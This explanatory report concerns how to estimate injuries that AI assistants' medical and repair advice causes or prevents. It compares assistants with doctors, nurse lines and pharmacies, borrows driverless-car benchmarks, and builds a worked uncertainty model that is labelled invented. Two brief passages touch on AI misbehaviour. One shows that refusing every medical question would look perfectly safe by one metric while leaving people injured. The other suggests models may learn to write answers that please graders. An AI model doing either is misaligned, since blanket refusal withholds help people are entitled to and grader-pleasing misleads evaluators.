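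OpenAI compared its model with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI, which is much better advice than most people could get at night. For the June 2026 announcement that also reported the 71% fall in factual problems, these physicians replied to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians then compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' and found fewer failures in them, including fewer missed warning signs, missed referrals and failures to ask for context.

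Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, found the reverse. They took 70 consecutive questions that clinicians had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany, and put them to ChatGPT 3.5. Three doctors compared its replies with the centre's. Each preferred the centre's reply on at least 68 of the 70 questions, and they found far more factual errors in ChatGPT's replies.

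| Evaluator's experience | Centre's replies with an error | ChatGPT's replies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| 4 years | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| 23 years | 17.1% | 55.7% |

ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. A patient who took insulin for pain could die of low blood sugar. The centre's worst errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that two of a patient's drugs together raise the risk of bleeding.

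The age of the model probably explains much of the difference. Krichevsky and colleagues published their paper in October 2025, but they used versions of ChatGPT from mid-2023, about three years older than GPT-5.5 Instant. The questions were also harder. Nearly all of them concerned a particular patient, often one taking several drugs, and the researchers entered them in German without explaining the clinicians' abbreviations. The human answers were stronger too, because a senior physician discussed and approved every reply, which typically took 30 to 120 minutes to prepare.

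But the model and date can't fully explain the different results. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, in which evaluators judged ChatGPT 3.5's answers to clinicians' drug questions at least as good as physicians' answers in 39 of 49 cases. Those evaluators knew which answers came from ChatGPT and weren't independent of the study. The German evaluators were supposed to be blinded, but they identified the AI's reply at least 69 times out of 70, and they were also authors of the paper. In both studies, the evaluators' opinions of AI could have affected the results.

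OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether its panel could tell the replies apart. Physicians also help OpenAI define what counts as a good reply, so its models may have learnt to write the kind of answer such a panel prefers.

Neither study measures the difference in danger. Krichevsky and colleagues didn't grade potential harm, and OpenAI gives no rate for any of the failures. An assistant can also have a higher average rating and still make a rare fatal error. Even if all 3,500 responses had come from GPT-5.5 Instant and none had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous responses could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200, by the rule of three. OpenAI's result is good evidence that a current assistant can write a better reply than a doctor who has only the same text, but it is weaker evidence about how the assistant compares with a doctor who can feel the child's neck for stiffness.

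### How often human advisers are wrong

Telephone advice lines are the closest human equivalent to an assistant, since the adviser can't examine the caller. *Development and testing of the KERNset*, which presents a tool for checking Dutch telephone triage, cites earlier research that found about 10% of contacts potentially unsafe because staff underestimated the urgency or the care needed. When researchers posed as patients with high-risk problems, the figure was about 50%. At least part of the difference comes from the choice of cases, which also affects the results of tests of assistants.

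That 50% isn't directly comparable with the 8% of breathing emergencies that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged. Xiao and colleagues gave ChatGPT written questions, while telephone staff usually have to question a caller to get the facts. The two groups of researchers also chose different emergencies.

Lines differ from one another as well. A review summarised in AHRQ's *Safety of clinical and non-clinical decision makers in telephone triage* found the lowest error rates where clinicians took the calls and had a good support system, such as electronic records with built-in triage guidance. (AHRQ is a US government agency for healthcare research.)

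Disagreement between advisers is easier to measure than error. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026), in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency*, studied 15,196 calls to a US nurse line in which the nurse consulted an emergency physician. The physician recommended more urgent care in 10% of these calls and less urgent care in 34%. Nurses chose which calls to discuss. Of the patients with upgraded calls who went to an emergency department, 88.5% were discharged, about the same share as when the physician had agreed with the original advice. For both reasons, the 10% isn't a rate of under-triage by nurses. The study didn't measure deaths or missed diagnoses.

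For family doctors, the best figures come from medical records. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) had pairs of doctors review 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices. The reviewers agreed that 4.3% of the consultations included at least a possible missed chance to make the right diagnosis. They rated the avoidable harm as moderate or severe in 37% of those cases, or about 1.6% of all consultations. Roughly half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis, so the rate of missed chances among the rest was 8% or 9%.

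These reviewers could read at least nine months of later notes, which graders of chat logs don't have. Hindsight reveals errors that nobody could see in the conversation, but it also makes some reasonable decisions look careless. Even with the later notes, the reviewers often disagreed at first. At least one reviewer saw a missed chance in 207 consultations, but both saw one independently in only 35 of them.

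The choice of definition matters even more. If 1.6% of England's 340 million consultations a year led to moderate or severe harm, the total would be 5.4 million. But Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues also cite an estimate of "avoidable significant harm" in UK primary care of 35.6 cases per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them from diagnostic errors. In a population of about 56 million, that is about 12,000 diagnostic cases a year, so the first figure is 450 times larger. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as harm, since "moderate" in the first study included distress that led to unnecessary sick leave. The same assistant could look far safer or far more dangerous than a family doctor, depending on which definition is used.

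Pharmacy studies use a method that would work well for testing assistants. For *Self-care counselling for gastrointestinal symptoms in community pharmacies* (Daoud, Alhanouti and colleagues, 2026), two students visited 50 Swedish pharmacies in autumn 2025. They asked for something for a father's heartburn or a mother's constipation, and mentioned the warning signs only if staff asked the right questions. Of 100 staff, 24 told them that the parent should see a doctor, and another 13 said so only if the medicine didn't help. Nobody asked about weight loss, a possible sign of cancer. *Do north-eastern German pharmacies recommend a necessary medical consultation for acute diarrhoea?* reports a better result, with staff recommending the necessary consultation in 59.8% of 199 visits about a grandmother's diarrhoea.

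Running the same scripts on an assistant would give a direct comparison with the 24%, but only for two illnesses. The result might not apply to other illnesses, since the Swedish staff immediately referred 34% of the heartburn cases but only 14% of the constipation cases.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* compares physicians with three symptom-checking apps on the same cases, using the same standard. Physicians rated the urgency too low in about 11% of cases, compared with 25% to 67% for the apps. However, only two physicians took part in this comparison, it used only cases with a correct diagnosis, and the apps were older products, not today's assistants.

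In *Accuracy, potential harm, weight stigma, and commercial influence in short-form social media* (Yoon, Velazquez and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked popular videos about weight-loss drugs for information that could plausibly lead a viewer to do something medically harmful, a definition close to that of an unsafe answer. They found directly unsafe clinical content in 20% of the videos on TikTok and 13% of those on YouTube Shorts. These figures aren't far from the 5% to 13.5% that Draelos and colleagues found for chatbots in 2024, but the chatbots were answering questions, while many of the videos were personal stories that gave hardly any advice. A fairer test would give an assistant questions from people who search for these drugs, and have the same physicians grade both its answers and the videos those people would have watched.

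Many other video studies measure quality instead of danger. In *An examination of the quality of kidney stone information*, 94% of TikTok videos scored 1 or less out of 5. A video can score that low by being short and vague, which is unlikely to hurt anyone.

None of these figures covers repair forums or hiking apps, whose risks could be quite different. On a forum, a dangerous reply about a fuse box may have several corrections beneath it. Graders should therefore judge the whole thread as the reader would have found it, including how long the first correction took to appear. Researchers could reuse the 600 electrical questions proposed earlier by searching for each one on a forum and giving the threads to the same panel of electricians.

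### Making the comparison fair

Advisers get different questions, and this alone can reverse a result. Suppose doctors mishandle 5% of emergencies and 0.5% of other cases, while an assistant mishandles 8% and 1%. The doctors are safer at both. But if emergencies make up 20% of the doctors' cases and 2% of the assistant's, the overall rates are

*doctors: 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1.4%*

*assistant: 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.14%*

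and the assistant looks safer. Applying the doctors' error rates to the assistant's mix of questions corrects this:

*doctors, with the assistant's questions: 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.59%*

The assistant's rate is then nearly twice as high as theirs. Two categories are too few in practice, because one kind of emergency can be much harder to recognise than another. The surest way to match difficulty is to give both advisers the same questions.

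A study that estimates excess injuries should let each adviser ask questions and use whatever information they would have in real life. Giving a doctor and an assistant the same text shows which writes the better reply, but it doesn't show what would happen to a patient, because a doctor in a clinic can also examine them. Similarly, an electrician can open the switch, and a friend may already know about the stomach ulcer. In some cases this will favour the assistant, since people may tell it things they would hide from a friend.

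The two groups being compared also have to be alike. People who call a nurse line may be more worried, older or better at describing symptoms than people who type a question to an assistant. Random assignment solves this. Bean and colleagues told a control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which is close to the right baseline, though nobody in that trial was actually ill. A company could recruit people with a real but minor problem, pay half of them to avoid assistants for a week, and compare what both groups did.

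Finally, the same graders should assess both sets of advice without knowing the source of each reply. Removing phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" wasn't enough to hide the source in Hannover, where ChatGPT's typical reply was more than twice as long as the centre's. An editor could reduce every reply to a list of recommended actions and warnings. This would make the source harder to guess, but it would also remove some of the tone and emphasis that affect whether people follow advice.

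Even in a perfectly matched comparison, an assistant and human advisers can have the same error rate and the same expected number of injuries, but injuries from the assistant's advice will come in larger clusters. Pharmacists each make their own mistakes, so a customer who asks a second one has a fair chance of hearing the right answer. But an assistant that has learnt a wrong fact about a drug may give everyone who asks about it the same wrong answer on the same day.

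### How researchers benchmark driverless cars

Researchers who study driverless cars have dealt with many of these problems. They divide the number of crashes by *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for a crash, which they usually measure in miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) rates such studies as stronger evidence than incident counts alone, but cautions that their validity depends on how researchers construct the benchmark for human drivers.

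Waymo, the US robotaxi company, publishes its own comparison. The version covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 works like this:

1. The company takes police-reported crashes and miles driven for ordinary passenger vehicles in the cities where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It adjusts these crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
3. It raises the human count of injury crashes, because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police.
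4. It divides crashes by miles for both groups and compares the rates.

The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Each adjustment affects that figure. If Waymo made the third adjustment by dividing by 0.68, skipping it would lower the human rate to 2.56 and the reduction to 74%. The human rate also depends on the city. It is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would lower the San Francisco reduction from 90% to 66%.

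The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until 2025 companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash for the full paper, *Rise of the machines*, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

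Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo cars and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If the researchers had counted every contact Waymo reported, Waymo's rate would have been roughly 7, and its cars would have looked more dangerous than human drivers. A study of advice would make the same mistake if it had experts search an assistant's answers for every flaw but counted only doctors' errors that led to a complaint.

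Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars can distort comparisons between driverless and human-driven cars. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. But about half of the driverless cars had no passenger to injure. Among those with passengers, the share was 44%, so the empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Similarly, assistants get questions from students, novelists and curious people who don't plan to act on the answers. These answers count towards the total but can hardly injure anyone, so an injury rate per answer makes the assistant look safer than it is for people who mean to act. A doctor's rate is less affected because nearly all patients have a real problem.

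The method does not work well for advice. Both kinds of car have odometers, but nobody counts how often people ask a relative about wiring, let alone how often they decide to leave a rash alone. A crash is also immediately visible and clearly involves the car, whereas bad advice causes injury through a person's decision to act on it, and the injury may come months later. Researchers therefore lack both exposure and injury data for most of the baseline.

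An injury rate also leaves out any extra activity the assistant causes. Suppose 10,000 people a year replace a socket without an assistant, and 1 in 1,000 is injured, for a total of ten injuries. If an assistant halves the risk per job but also makes the job look easier, so that 25,000 people try it, injuries rise to 12 or 13. Driverless taxis can create extra journeys too, but advice can lead people to do electrical work they would never have attempted themselves. A good benchmark for repairs would therefore cover everyone who wants the job done, including those who would otherwise have hired a professional or lived with the broken socket.

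### Injuries prevented and injuries caused

The argument for counting prevented injuries is that any decision about an assistant affects them too. If a company counted only the injuries its assistant caused, it could get a perfect score by having the assistant refuse every medical question. In the example of the two groups of parents, refusing would prevent 12 injuries in the first group but allow 26 in the second that an answer would have prevented. Those 26 would never appear in a complaint or a lawsuit, because nobody would connect them with an answer the assistant didn't give.

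A single net figure hides how many people end up worse off. The medical reference service Epocrates summarises a 2025 study by Zeltzer and colleagues, which compared an AI's first recommendations with physicians' final decisions in online urgent care visits (461 of them, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM). Reviewers rated the AI's recommendation as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physician's in 67.1%, a net difference of ten points. In direct comparisons, the AI did better in 20.8% of visits and the physicians in 11.3%, so replacing the physicians would have meant better recommendations in about 96 visits and worse ones in about 52. The reviewers knew which recommendations were the AI's, which could have biased their ratings. These figures also aren't counts of injuries, since a worse recommendation doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

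The people an assistant's advice injures often differ in important ways from the people it protects. In the invented example, parents with a good nurse line bear the extra injuries, and parents without one get the benefit. Sometimes the injured person never chose to ask the assistant, like an infant or a neighbour whose flat catches fire. Many people also hold a company more responsible for an injury it causes than for one it fails to prevent. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, one each involving Uber and Cruise, were enough to shut down driverless programmes, though the crashes may not have been typical.

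Separate totals for injuries caused and injuries prevented are harder to obtain, however. Suppose a trial gives an assistant to 1,000 people and leaves another 1,000 to their usual sources, and 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second are injured. The assistant prevented ten more injuries than it caused. But nobody can see how the same person would have fared in the other group, so we can't tell whether it prevented ten and caused none, or prevented 30 and caused 20. Having experts grade both advisers' answers to the same question, as in the urgent-care study, narrows the range but relies on their judgement of what would have happened.

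Totals for different groups of people are a practical substitute. Waymo reports injury crashes separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, with reductions of 93%, 86% and 82%, so readers can check that greater safety for one of these groups doesn't come with more injuries in another. An assistant's figures could be divided by age, country, time of day and the source each person would otherwise have used. In the example, this breakdown would show the company that it could still prevent the 26 injuries, and avoid most of the other 12, by giving daytime users the number of their nurse line.

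## Combining the parts into an estimate of injuries

A company can only divide its assistant's injuries by age, country or time of day once it has an estimate to divide. To get one, researchers multiply the shares from the earlier steps and subtract the injuries that would have happened anyway:

*excess injuries = N × a × u × f × h − baseline injuries*

*N* is the number of answers in a given period, *a* is the share that someone could act on, *u* is the share of those actionable answers that are unsafe, *f* is the share of unsafe answers that people follow, and *h* is the share of followed answers that injure someone. Researchers make a separate estimate for each area of advice, such as medicines, wiring or home canning, and add up the results. Groups with an unusual baseline also need a separate estimate. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure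 of nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities, where the alternative is often no care.

The subtraction replaces the last factor in the original product, the chance that the injury would not have happened otherwise. Using both would remove the same injuries twice. A complete calculation also includes injuries that start with someone misunderstanding a safe answer, both with the assistant and under the baseline.

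The company could also easily apply *a* twice by mistake. It should multiply by *a* if graders find one unsafe answer per 1,000 in actionable traffic. If they find one per 1,000 in all traffic, that rate already includes *a*, and multiplying by 20% again would make the result five times too low.

### A worked example

Every number here is invented. The last column gives the logarithm to base 10, which turns the multiplication into a sum.

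| Step | Value | Remaining | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a week | 1 billion | 1 billion | 9.0 |
| Someone could act on it | 20% | 200 million | −0.7 |
| Unsafe | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | −3.0 |
| Followed | 1 in 10 | 20,000 | −1.0 |
| Injures someone | 1 in 100 | 200 | −2.0 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **2.3** |

The result is 200 injuries a week before subtracting the baseline. Now suppose that each of the four shares is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, meaning that its 95% interval runs from a tenth of the value to ten times the value. Multiplying all the lowest values gives 0.02 injuries a week, and multiplying all the highest gives 2 million. But that would require all four errors to be as large as possible and in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel out. On the log scale a factor of ten is 1 unit, and independent errors combine as

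*√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2*

Two units is a factor of 100, so the range is 2 to 20,000 injuries a week. The top of that range is too high because it multiplies a 20% share by ten, and a share can't be 200%. Capping every share at 100% lowers the top to roughly 15,000.

The 200 is the median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. With the shares capped, the average over all the possibilities is about 2,300, because the range extends much further up than down. A company that budgets for 200 injuries is therefore preparing for less than a tenth of the expected number.

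Logarithms can't be used once the baseline is subtracted, because excess injuries can be negative. Researchers then use a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each share from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the estimate's range.

It can be much easier to find out whether the assistant increases or reduces injuries than by how much. Suppose 1.2 in 1,000 pieces of advice would be unsafe under the baseline, compared with 1 in 1,000 from the assistant. If people follow unsafe advice from both equally often and get hurt equally often when they do, the baseline is 240 injuries a week and the assistant prevents 40 of them. The true values of *f* and *h* could change that reduction to 0.4 or 4,000, but they can't turn it into an increase. However, if people follow the assistant's unsafe advice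 20% more often than unsafe advice from the baseline, the benefit disappears.

### Why the links are not independent

The product is exact if researchers measure each share among the people and answers remaining after the previous step. In practice, they take *f* from one study and *h* from another, and the two studies cover different people and mistakes.

This can inflate the result when some of the advice is absurd. Suppose half of the 200,000 unsafe answers are absurd, such as recommending a hundredfold dose, and half are plausible. People follow 1% of the absurd answers and 19% of the plausible ones, which averages 10%. The absurd answers injure 1.9% of the people who follow them and the plausible ones injure 0.1%, which averages 1%. Both averages match the worked example, but the total is 38 injuries a week instead of 200 because people mostly ignore the most dangerous advice.

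Vulnerable users, by contrast, raise the total. Suppose 10% of actionable answers go to people who are five times as likely as the average user to get an unsafe answer, and five times as likely to be hurt if they follow one. If the overall averages stay the same, the total rises to about 560 injuries a week, and 90% of them happen to this group.

Some evidence supports this second pattern. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donated histories, symptom questions, which are among the riskiest, made up 14.9% of health conversations for Brazilian users aged 18 to 25 and 21.6% for those over 35. When the AI grader could see what people had revealed in earlier chats, conversations with users over 35 were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those with the youngest group, after adjusting for topic and original score. The researchers attribute this to what older users disclose, such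 as chronic conditions and medicines, and not to the model treating them worse.

Researchers can't use those ratings directly as *u*, though, because the grader already considered how likely the advice was to harm that particular person. Multiplying by a higher *h* for vulnerable people would count their vulnerability twice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores the likelihood of harm to the specific user separately from its severity, which helps, but its seven-point likelihood scale runs from "negligible" to "virtually certain" and doesn't give probabilities. Researchers would still have to find out how often people at each point on the scale get hurt.

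Some people are also more likely than others to follow advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that when the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more and were more familiar with it were less likely to reach the right answer. If the same people also ask the most questions, averaging over users will underestimate *f*, which should be an average over answers.

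Both *u* and *h* also depend on what counts as an error. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* found actual harm from about 10 in every 1,000 errors in prescriptions for children, before the hospital introduced the electronic system. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found harm in 43 of 52 patients with a diagnostic error, or 83%. A missed diagnosis is probably worse than a typical prescribing error, but the two studies also used different thresholds for what counts as an error. Graders with a high threshold for calling an answer unsafe find fewer unsafe answers, but a larger share of those cause injury. Combining *u* from graders with a low threshold and *h* from graders with a high one could make an estimate many times too high.

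The same connection narrows the range if it is used consistently, because an overestimate of *u* goes with an underestimate of *h*. If the two errors had a correlation of −0.8, the half-width on the log scale would fall from 2 to √(4 − 1.6), or 1.55, and the range would be about 6 to 7,000.

### Published estimates of the same kind

Published estimates for AI mostly count unsafe or undesired responses, not the injuries that result. Draelos and colleagues, for example, estimate two million unsafe answers a month. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) interpolates the number of Americans who use chatbots each week, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applies OpenAI's ratios of desired to undesired responses in one category of conversation. Its point estimates of undesired responses rise from 2.4 million to 4 million a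 month. Even if each conversation became safer, growth in use could more than offset the improvement. The method assumes that other companies' assistants behave like OpenAI's, and OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over those two years.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) comes closer to the full model. It multiplies the failure rate on a benchmark by a combined term for how often such failures lead to harm in real use, and then by the severity of each harm. The paper calls this "explicitly illustrative". The formula starts from test failures, which may be far more common than failures in real traffic, and has no term for the baseline.

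Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, multiplied the number of people who get each dangerous disease by the rates of error and harm. About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year. Doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 17.5% of cases, and 9.8% of all cases, or about 94,000 people, end in death or permanent disability after such an error. Vascular diseases, infections and cancers together account for 603,000 serious harms a year. In clinical studies, these three groups account for 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get a total of 795,000 a year, with a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.

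That range spans less than a factor of two because the inputs were good. The error rates for the 15 main diseases came from 47 studies with almost 943,000 patients. By contrast, a review of misdiagnosis in US emergency departments took its death rate from a Canadian study in which one of 503 patients died. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, criticised the review and calculated that a proper 95% interval would run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. If one input is based on a single event, the final estimate will be nearly useless even when the other inputs are excellent.

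For medicines, Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, multiplied the number of opportunities for error in England, such as each item prescribed or dose given, by published error rates. This gave 237 million errors a year, 2% of which could cause severe harm. They had no data linking these errors to harm in patients, so they estimated deaths separately, from hospital studies of harm caused by medicines. Counting only harm that was "definitely" avoidable gave 1,708 deaths. Adding harm that was probably avoidable gave 14,013, about eight times as many, and the highest scenario gave 22,303. The total therefore depends heavily on judging what would have happened anyway, which would be at least as hard for a conversation with an assistant.

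Food safety researchers work in the opposite direction, from recorded cases up to the true number. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, start with 72,218 laboratory-confirmed *Campylobacter* infections a year. They multiply by 52.8 to allow for people who never saw a doctor, gave no sample or got a false negative, then remove the 19% who caught it abroad and keep the 57% who caught it from food:

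*72,218 × 52.8 × 0.81 × 0.57 = 1.76 million*

Scallan Walter and colleagues published an estimate of 1.87 million, the average of 10,000 simulations. Researchers could estimate injuries from advice in the same way, by multiplying the number of cases that hospitals record by the total number of cases per recorded case. If hospitals record the assistant's part in only 1 in 20 of these injuries, the multiplier is 20. Scallan Walter and colleagues used a population survey to estimate how many people with diarrhoea see a doctor and give a sample. Researchers would first have to run an equivalent survey for injuries from advice.

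### Weighting injuries by severity

*LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts a single fatal answer from an AI medical adviser with mild harms that affect most users, and argues that risk management has to account for both. How two harms compare can depend heavily on whether we count cases or deaths. For example, norovirus causes about 5.5 million foodborne illnesses a year in the US and *Listeria* about 1,250, but Scallan Walter and colleagues attribute almost the same number of deaths to each (174 and 172).

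*Disability-adjusted life years* (DALYs) put deaths and injuries on one scale. A death counts as the years the person would otherwise have lived. An injury counts as its duration in years multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The table applies this to the 200 weekly injuries, assuming they follow the invented pattern for electrical injuries used earlier. The weights and durations are also invented: a mild injury has a weight of 0.05 and lasts a week, a moderate one 0.2 and two months, and a severe one 0.3 and 20 years. Each death is assumed to lose 40 years of life.

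| Severity | Injuries a week | DALYs each | DALYs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 180 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 16 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| Severe | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Death | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **58.7** |

The one death accounts for 68% of total DALYs, and the 196 mild and moderate injuries account for about 1%. One death adds as many DALYs as about 40,000 mild injuries. If a new version of the assistant prevented every mild injury but caused one more death every ten weeks, the number of injuries would fall sharply while total DALYs rose.

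The drawback is that the total now depends mostly on the share of injuries that are fatal, the number researchers know least about. If 1 injury in 1,000 is fatal instead of 5, the total falls from 58.7 to about 27 DALYs. The total also depends on age, since an infant's death counts for about twice as much as a death in the table. A report should therefore give the number of injuries at each level alongside the DALYs, so readers can apply their own weights.

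### Using injury records to narrow the range

Suppose a country has a tenth of the assistant's traffic, and its hospitals treat 250,000 injuries a week. Staff ask 50,000 injured patients where they got advice, and none had followed an unsafe answer from the assistant. By the rule of three, injuries from its unsafe answers make up at most 6 in 100,000 of those treated, or 15 a week in that country and 150 worldwide. If only moderate, severe and fatal injuries reach a hospital, and these are 1 in 10 of all injuries, as in the table above, the worldwide limit for injuries of any severity is 1,500 a week, down from 20,000 before the survey.

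Researchers can do better than cutting off the range at 1,500, because finding no cases in the survey is also stronger evidence against 1,000 injuries a week than against 100. Bayes' rule weights each possible total by the chance that the survey would have found no cases if that total were correct. Applying the rule to the original range of 2 to 20,000 gives a range of about 1 to 700 and lowers the middle estimate from 200 to about 55.

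This limit depends on the survey's accuracy. If half of the patients who had followed such advice don't admit it, the limit doubles to 3,000. A survey of injured patients also misses harm from under-triage. The limit applies to the injuries that follow unsafe answers, but the excess also depends on the baseline.

Comparing a model's results with records can also show that the model is wrong. Newman-Toker and colleagues checked their total against autopsies. Their main estimate implied that misdiagnosis contributed to 14.1% of all US deaths, while the estimate from hospital autopsies was 8.4% (interval 5.2% to 13.1%). They had expected the autopsy figure to be lower, and their estimate for hospital inpatients alone fell within the ranges from autopsies and from hospital reviews. Still, the mismatch is a reason to give weight to their more cautious figure of 549,000 serious harms, which counts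 a disease only if it was the main diagnosis when the patient left hospital and implies that misdiagnosis contributed to 9.8% of deaths.

### Which link to measure next

On the log scale, each link's contribution to the uncertainty is the square of its half-width. In the worked example all four links contribute a quarter, so measuring one of them perfectly would narrow the range only from 2–20,000 to about 4–11,000. Real links will be less even. Suppose that after some research the uncertainties look like this:

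| Link | Uncertain by a factor of | Half-width squared | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could act on it | 2 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Unsafe | 10 | 1.00 | 28% |
| Followed | 4 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Injures someone | 30 | 2.18 | 60% |

The estimate now ranges from about 2.5 to 16,000 injuries. If experts graded enough answers to know the unsafe share exactly, the range would still be 5 to 8,400. Measuring the last link to within a factor of three would narrow it to 10 to 4,000, and might cost much less. For example, poison centres already record what happened to people who took a given overdose, whatever the reason. Researchers could match those outcomes to the wrong doses that graders find.

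Newman-Toker and colleagues looked for the most important inputs by setting each one in turn to the low and high ends of its range. Their total was most sensitive to the harm rates for stroke and the most common infections. This method also works when researchers add up several areas of advice or subtract a baseline, where the squares no longer apply. The most valuable input to measure can also depend on the outcome. For DALYs, it would often be the share of injuries that are fatal.

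### What a usable report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation with a different assumption. To do that, they need to know each share and its range, which links the researchers treated as independent, and the items in the next table. The table shows how a company might report the invented example after the hospital survey.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 4.2 with web search, free and paid |
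| Dates | 1 March to 31 May 2027 |
| Denominator | 200 million actionable answers a week out of 1 billion, excluding deleted chats |
| Grader accuracy | Flags 90% of unsafe answers and passes 99.9% of safe ones, checked by experts on this version |
| Injuries | 55 a week, 95% range 1 to 700, with separate figures for each level of severity |
| Baseline | 66 injuries a week from the sources that a random sample of users said they would have used |
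| Excess injuries | 11 fewer a week, 95% range 300 fewer to 200 more |

The version and dates matter because a company can change a model's instructions without renaming it, and because dangerous questions vary with the season. The grader's accuracy has to be measured on the same version. In this example, the range in the last row shows that the company doesn't yet know whether its assistant prevents more injuries than it causes. Without that row, a truthful announcement that the assistant prevents 11 injuries a week would be misleading.
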